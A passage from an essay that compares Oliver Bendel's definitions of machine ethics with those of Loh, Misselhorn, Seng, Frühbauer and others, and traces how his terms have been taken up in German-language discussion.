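They treat deception the same way. Under robot ethics, they ask whether a manufacturer intended a robot to deceive people and how a lying robot affects the way people live together. Under machine ethics, they discuss how to make a robot lie, or how to make it disturb the illusion by saying that it is only a machine.

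Using "robot ethics" in two senses does little harm as long as writers say which one they mean. But the double usage suggests that the term names a topic more than a discipline. Bendel can classify any question about robots without it, by asking whether a person or a machine is acting.

### Algorithm ethics and AI ethics

Bendel says less about algorithm ethics. In his AI & Society article, he notes that people use the term partly as a synonym for machine ethics and partly for the ethics of search engines, menu lists and big data, but he does not choose between these uses. By his criterion, the second would mostly be information ethics, as long as the questions are about what companies and users do with search engines and data.

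Bendel teaches AI ethics, but a definition of it is hard to find in his writing. Bendel and Kreis have separate sections on robot ethics, machine ethics and information ethics, but none on AI ethics. The term is also missing from *Terms and Concepts Introduced by Oliver Bendel*, but this means little because the list covers terms he introduced or significantly shaped, and AI ethics was in wide use without him.

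Bendel discusses AI ethics under other names. At the end of his 2018 lecture, he gave information ethics the task of raising questions about AI and robotics and helping people answer them, and left building moral machines to machine ethics. Bendel and Kreis likewise assign moral questions about the use of AI systems to information ethics. They also discuss the guidelines on AI and robots that companies, professional associations and the EU have published. Many people would call this AI ethics, but Bendel and Kreis use the phrase "ethics industry". The experts they questioned generally thought the guidelines were important but complained that they were too general.

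These passages suggest a definition of AI ethics that Bendel does not himself give. AI ethics would be an umbrella term for information ethics where people use AI systems and machine ethics where an AI system is itself the subject of morality. It would cover both questions about Pepper in the table, one on shops reading customers' emotions and the other on Pepper showing emotions it doesn't have. Bendel keeps these questions apart, so the term would be useful as the name of a course but of little use in his classification.

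### Is machine ethics on a level with human ethics?

The criterion seems to imply a place for machine ethics, but Bendel has never settled on one. In the ict article, he writes that one can put it inside information ethics and technology ethics or on the same level as human ethics. He repeats the choice in his English articles of 2013 and 2015. In the APuZ essay, he calls machine ethics a counterpart (*Pendant*) to human ethics but adds that it may only be an exceptional case of applied ethics. He says it doesn't quite seem to fit among the classical field ethics because its answer to the question about the subject is different. Bendel and Kreis still list several options in 2021. The subtitle of Bendel's 2016 dictionary of information ethics also leaves the place of machine ethics open, describing the contents as basic knowledge from computer, net and new-media ethics "as well as machine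 ethics".

Some of these options fit his criterion better than others. If information ethics belongs to human ethics because its subjects are human, then a discipline whose subjects are machines can't simply be a part of it. Machine ethics would have to be a counterpart to human ethics, or at least an exception. Bendel doesn't draw this conclusion. He may regard the classification as a matter of convenience, which would match his general tolerance of other people's terms.

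The "proxy machine" in *Terms and Concepts Introduced by Oliver Bendel* suggests instead that machine ethics could easily fit inside technology ethics or information ethics. If a vacuum cleaner only stands in for its owner, it is natural to call the owner the subject of morality.

### Janina Loh's objection

Loh rejects the idea that machine ethics is a counterpart to human ethics and classes it as a field ethics. Loh's reason is that ethics since Aristotle has dealt with human customs and the good life, and has presupposed that only humans are agents, whose conduct is shaped by intentions, norms and reasons. Loh distinguishes field ethics for special areas of human life, such as medicine, war and business, from field ethics for dealing with something that isn't human, which include animal, environmental and machine ethics. Robot ethics is a part of machine ethics, because all robots are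 machines but not all machines are robots.

Loh objects that Bendel puts machine ethics on a level with human ethics after agreeing with the traditional view that ethics is usually about the morality of humans. This isn't quite a contradiction, because Bendel's word "usually" (*üblicherweise*) allows exceptions. But the objection does make the word "counterpart" seem too strong, since a few machines that follow moral rules may be an exception to the tradition without needing a discipline of equal rank.

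The argument that robot ethics is part of machine ethics because all robots are machines works only if machine ethics covers every moral question about machines. On Loh's account it does, and machine ethics is already a field ethics, so Loh can call robot ethics both a field ethics and a special field of machine ethics. For Bendel, whether a care home should replace its nurses with robots is a question about machines but not one for machine ethics, because the care home is acting. This is also why he needs the word "unless" in his formula.

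Much of the disagreement is therefore about classification, and either author could accept the other's scheme without giving up a question. Loh's robot ethics includes the questions of whether robots can be moral agents and which values people should build into them. Bendel would assign both to machine ethics. Loh also includes the question of what people reveal about themselves when they treat robots badly, which Bendel would assign to a field ethics.

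The more important question is whether a machine can be a subject of morality at all. Loh treats this as a question for robot ethicists to investigate, and argues that robots would deserve a place in ethics even if the answer were no. Bendel can set machine ethics beside human ethics only if machines can be subjects, at least in his thin sense of the word. If they cannot, his prototypes and design methods would remain, but they would belong to some branch of applied ethics.

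The two also differ on whether robots are objects of morality. Loh counts houses, cars, smartphones and landscapes among the objects of moral action, and leaves open whether a robot has value in itself or only as a means. In the APuZ essay, Bendel writes that people may hit or destroy a robot as they like, and that if somebody regrets it, that person is the object of morality. He compares robots to teddy bears and sacred stones, which matter morally only because they belong to someone or interest someone. Anyone who thinks a smartphone has only instrumental value can accept both descriptions, so this is again partly a dispute about the word "object". The dispute becomes substantive if a robot might have value in itself, but Bendel sees no evidence of such value in present machines.

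## How far are his definitions used in German-language discussion?

German-language authors have taken up some of Bendel's examples and terms, but it is hard to find one who adopts his whole definition without having written with him. Several philosophers cite him but define the field in their own way, and others define it without citing him. The word *Maschinenethik* on its own is weak evidence of his influence, because it is the literal German translation of "machine ethics". It would be stronger evidence if an independent author adopted the ideas peculiar to Bendel, that machine ethics is a design discipline and that it builds immoral machines as well as moral ones.

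Both ideas appear in the research report *Soziale Roboter, Empathie und Emotionen* ("Social robots, empathy and emotions"), but Bendel co-wrote its ethics chapter with Jeanne Kreis. They liken machine ethics to business informatics, which also creates an artefact in order to study and improve it. Bendel's idea of a design discipline may come from business informatics, which is his own subject. They cite six works for their basic definition of machine ethics, three of them by Bendel. So the chapter is good evidence of what he thought in 2021, but not of independent use. The same goes for the 2025 paper on Miss Tammy, which he wrote with the student who built the chatbot.

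### Misselhorn's "artificial morality"

The closest independent match to Bendel's definitions comes from the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn. In *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* ("Basic questions of machine ethics", 2018), she distinguishes an ethics for machines from an ethics for people who deal with machines. How people should handle nuclear power, for example, is a question for ordinary technology ethics. Machine ethics covers whether and how people can build machines that make and carry out moral decisions themselves, and whether people should build them.

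Misselhorn's account largely agrees with Bendel's. Like him, she explains the field by comparing it with artificial intelligence, but she uses the English phrase "artificial morality" where he writes *maschinelle Moral*. Artificial morality aims to give artificial systems the ability to decide and act morally. She thinks machines can be moral agents in a functional sense if they meet certain conditions, but not full moral agents, because they lack consciousness, free will and the capacity for self-reflection.

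Her answer to the objection that the programmer makes the decision differs from Bendel's. A chess program plays far better than the people who wrote it, so they can't have programmed in the best move for each position. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. This is better than Bendel's remark that a car cannot not decide, but it works only for systems whose choices the developers can't foresee, which excludes LADYBIRD because anyone can read its whole decision tree.

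Misselhorn and Bendel also draw the limits of the field differently. For Misselhorn, whether people should build a moral machine is a question within machine ethics, so a machine ethicist can conclude that nobody should build a certain machine. She answers the question separately for each area of use. She is most favourable to care systems and sees fundamental moral objections to autonomous weapons and cars. Bendel, by contrast, holds that a ban on military drones is not a matter for machine ethics.

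Misselhorn's definition doesn't cover immoral machines. LIEBOT can't make moral decisions, so in her terms it would be an ordinary machine with a bad rule. She could still study it for comparison, but her definition doesn't make building it part of machine ethics. The machines she calls both tempting and morally problematic are those that can act morally.

Misselhorn (2019) makes machine ethics a subdiscipline of robot ethics in *Roboterethik*, a paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. This reverses Bendel's older formula, in which robot ethics is a special field of machine ethics. In her scheme, machine ethics deals with the growing intelligence and autonomy of robots. She places it alongside the ethics of human-machine interaction, which deals with robots' appearance and how they interact with people. Questions in the latter field include whether a robot deceives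 people when it seems to have feelings, and whether people owe it any restraint even though it has no feelings.

Bendel and Kreis discuss similar questions under robot ethics, so the two schemes differ more in their labels than in how they divide the questions. But Misselhorn treats machine ethics as a part of robot ethics, which causes a problem with chatbots such as GOODBOT. She defines a robot as an electromechanical machine with a processor, sensors and effectors (parts that act on the surroundings). GOODBOT doesn't fit this definition, so it would fall under machine ethics but not under robot ethics, a problem that Bendel's ordering of the fields avoids.

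Misselhorn takes only an example from Bendel. Both of her texts use a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a ladybird or a spider to show that even a simple machine can face a moral choice. She mentions a prototype with an optional "kill button" for spiders, and in the foundation paper she credits Bendel's LADYBIRD article for it. The paper cites no other work of his, and her argument would hold with any other small animal.

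The foundation paper also recommends that a care system adapt to its user's values, since one person may care more about privacy and another about avoiding health risks. This resembles Bendel's morality menu, but Misselhorn doesn't cite him for it, and two people thinking about machines in private homes could easily arrive at the same idea. She adds the condition that the user must be mentally able to make basic decisions about their own life.

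Bendel and Kreis, in turn, follow Misselhorn's account of how to put morality into a machine, which divides methods into "top-down" ones that start from general rules and "bottom-up" ones that start from individual cases. Bendel relies on Misselhorn more here than she relies on him for anything.

### Seng and Frühbauer

In the doctoral dissertation *Zur Ethik künstlicher Intelligenz* ("On the ethics of artificial intelligence"), the philosopher Leonie Seng (2023) quotes Bendel's definition in order to set it aside, and asks whether a machine could do ethics itself. Such a machine would have to weigh positions against each other and give reasons for norms, not just follow them. In Bendel's vocabulary, LADYBIRD has morality but no ethics, and Seng asks what a machine would need to have ethics.

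Seng distinguishes three meanings of *Maschinenethik*: an ethics that people make for people who deal with technical systems, an ethics that people make for the benefit of machines, and an ethics that machines develop themselves. She calls the first *Menschenethik* (human ethics), a word she borrows from Bendel. Bendel contrasts human ethics with machine ethics, but Seng treats it as one of the meanings of "machine ethics".

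Seng then quotes Misselhorn, who describes the subject of machine ethics as the development of moral machines, and Bendel, who describes it as the morality in the machine. Seng replaces both with an ethics that technical systems produce themselves, at first along the lines of human values. Her proposal doesn't depend on Bendel's definition. It does need the distinction between ethics and morality, but German philosophers share that distinction, so she didn't have to get it from him.

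Seng counts more machines as moral subjects than Bendel does. She adopts a wide sense of "moral" from the philosopher Gerhard Ernst, in which every question about what to do is a moral one, even whether to have vanilla pudding or a strawberry tart for dessert. She reasons that an algorithm, as a procedure for solving a problem, answers a question about what to do and is therefore a moral subject by definition. She treats this only as a starting point for a longer analysis. On this definition, though, any robot vacuum cleaner is a moral subject, including one that sucks up every insect in its path. Bendel's narrower definition requires the machine to apply a moral rule or weigh moral consequences, which distinguishes LADYBIRD from other robot vacuum cleaners.

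The most direct rejection is in a footnote to Frühbauer's 2021 chapter *Künstliche Intelligenz, Autonomie und Verantwortung* (Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy and Responsibility). Frühbauer cites Bendel, Loh and Misselhorn on the difference between machine ethics and robot ethics, but doubts that one can say, as Bendel does, that machine ethics produces moral and immoral machines. He adds that Bendel's foundation for the field leaves him with "intellectual unease" because it lacks rigour and system, and that Loh's and Misselhorn's accounts are better constructed.

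Frühbauer doesn't give examples of the missing rigour, and he misquotes the term he objects to. Bendel's word is *Gestaltungsdisziplin* (design discipline), but Frühbauer writes *Gestaltungsprinzip* (design principle). It would be odd to call an academic field a principle. His complaint that Bendel is unsystematic is fairer, since Bendel has spread his definition over short entries and essays that don't always agree, and has for years left open where machine ethics belongs.

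The footnote reflects a disagreement about what ethicists do. Frühbauer sees machine ethics as a continuation of the technology ethics established in the 1980s. For him, it asks how to judge the idea of giving machines moral abilities, and what this would require technically. In his view, machine ethicists assess such machines and don't have to build them. He also finds it striking that a German handbook of applied ethics from 2011 has no entry for machine ethics or robot ethics. It covers such questions, if at all, under technology ethics or information ethics. German reference works therefore had a gap when Bendel published his first entry a year later.

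### Machine ethics without Bendel

Rath, Krotz and Karmasin's *Maschinenethik* (2019), a rival collection, came out in the same year as the bound volume of Bendel's handbook. Their introduction defines the field, and its references include nothing by Bendel. They regard machine ethics as a field ethics and as part of media ethics, the ethics of public communication. In their view, it is always an ethics of human beings with regard to machines and needs no new ethical theory, though machines raise new questions about responsibility and justice. They allow that this might change if technical systems one day take over responsibility for whole areas of life.

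They also distinguish machine ethics proper from the merely mechanised application of morality. LADYBIRD and GOODBOT fit the latter description rather well, so on this account Bendel's prototypes would be at most a minor part of the discipline he thinks they exemplify. Other contributors are even more sceptical. Julchen Brieger argues that no machine can act in Kant's sense, and Karsten Weber argues that the idea of machine ethics is senseless.

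Friedrich Krotz's own chapter is relevant to Bendel's defence of metaphors. Krotz studied how people treat AIBO, Sony's robot dog. When somebody says "look him in the face", everybody looks at a certain piece of aluminium and plastic, although it has neither a face nor eyes. Krotz warns that using words for people and animals to describe machines brings in false assumptions about what the machine is doing. Bendel and Kreis answer this kind of worry by saying that "machine morality" is a technical term. Their answer is enough for readers who know the definition, but it doesn't help the owner of a robot dog whose manual encourages the confusion.

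*Ethische Aspekte der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Fritz, Weber and colleagues, 2019), a text on ethical aspects of AI from the business school FOM, mentions neither Bendel nor the word *Maschinenethik*, although Bendel published his definition in a business encyclopedia. It applies Kant's ethics of duty and Hans Jonas's ethics of responsibility to digital assistants, and also discusses Asimov's laws of robotics. Fritz and colleagues conclude that there are as yet no concrete instructions for programming AI ethically. However, Bendel had published such instructions for one household appliance two years earlier, in LADYBIRD's annotated decision tree. Fritz and colleagues also remark that programmers can give an AI reverence for life only as fixed rules, which is how LADYBIRD protects ladybirds.

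### Parliament, civic education and the press

Bendel has had more success getting a hearing than getting others to use his terms. In 2016 the Bundestag's committee on the Digital Agenda asked him how to ensure that robots meet ethical criteria. He answered that people should design machines as moral machines, which is the task of machine ethics, and should also involve information ethics, technology ethics and medical ethics. He said these three fields deal less with robots as subjects of morality than with people as objects of morality. He didn't want every machine to be a moral machine, and he opposed complex moral machines that decide whether people live or die.

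In its questions, the committee mentioned ethics commissions, ethical dilemmas and ethical criteria, but not machine ethics. Bendel introduced the term in his answers, where he also complained that German universities hardly knew or supported machine ethics and robot ethics, although the media reported on them widely. He had an interest in saying so, but his complaint fits Frühbauer's observation about the 2011 handbook.

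In 2018, the Federal Agency for Civic Education's magazine published two accounts of *Maschinenethik*, one by Bendel and one by Misselhorn, and only one of them calls for immoral machines. The editors' invitation to Bendel shows that they thought he was worth reading, but not that they preferred his definition.

Journalists have used *Maschinenethiker* (machine ethicist) as a job title. Raukamp introduces Bendel this way in *Maschinenethik*, an undated interview for the computer magazine *Mac Life*. This suggests that an editor expected readers to understand the word, or at least to guess its meaning. Using the title does not require a view on whether machine ethicists should build anything.

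### *Maschinenethik* and *KI-Ethik* since 2024

The term *KI-Ethik* (AI ethics) may have replaced *Maschinenethik* (machine ethics) in recent years, but there is little evidence of this. Seng still uses both terms. Her title refers to the ethics of artificial intelligence, but her argument is about machine ethics, and she lists the two as separate field ethics.

The clearest uses of *Maschinenethik* or its English equivalent after 2023 come from Bendel's own projects and websites. *A Look Back at GOODBOT* describes Miss Tammy as an application of machine ethics to large language models. The website also classified "Formal Ethical Agents and Robots", a November 2024 workshop, as machine ethics, but the workshop was held in Manchester, England, and the classification is the website's own. *Terms and Concepts Introduced by Oliver Bendel* lists his own terms, but it can't show how far other people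 have adopted them.

The independent works date from 2018 to 2023, apart from the undated interview, and most of their authors are academics with an interest in philosophy. These works are too few to show how common Bendel's definition is, and too old to show which word German ethics councils, textbooks and newspapers prefer now. *Maschinenethik* and *KI-Ethik* could also coexist, since *KI-Ethik* covers what companies and users do with AI, which Bendel never counted as machine ethics. Even a reliable count of the word *Maschinenethik* would be poor evidence for the spread of Bendel's definition, because Misselhorn, Seng, and Rath and his co-editors all use the word to mean different things.
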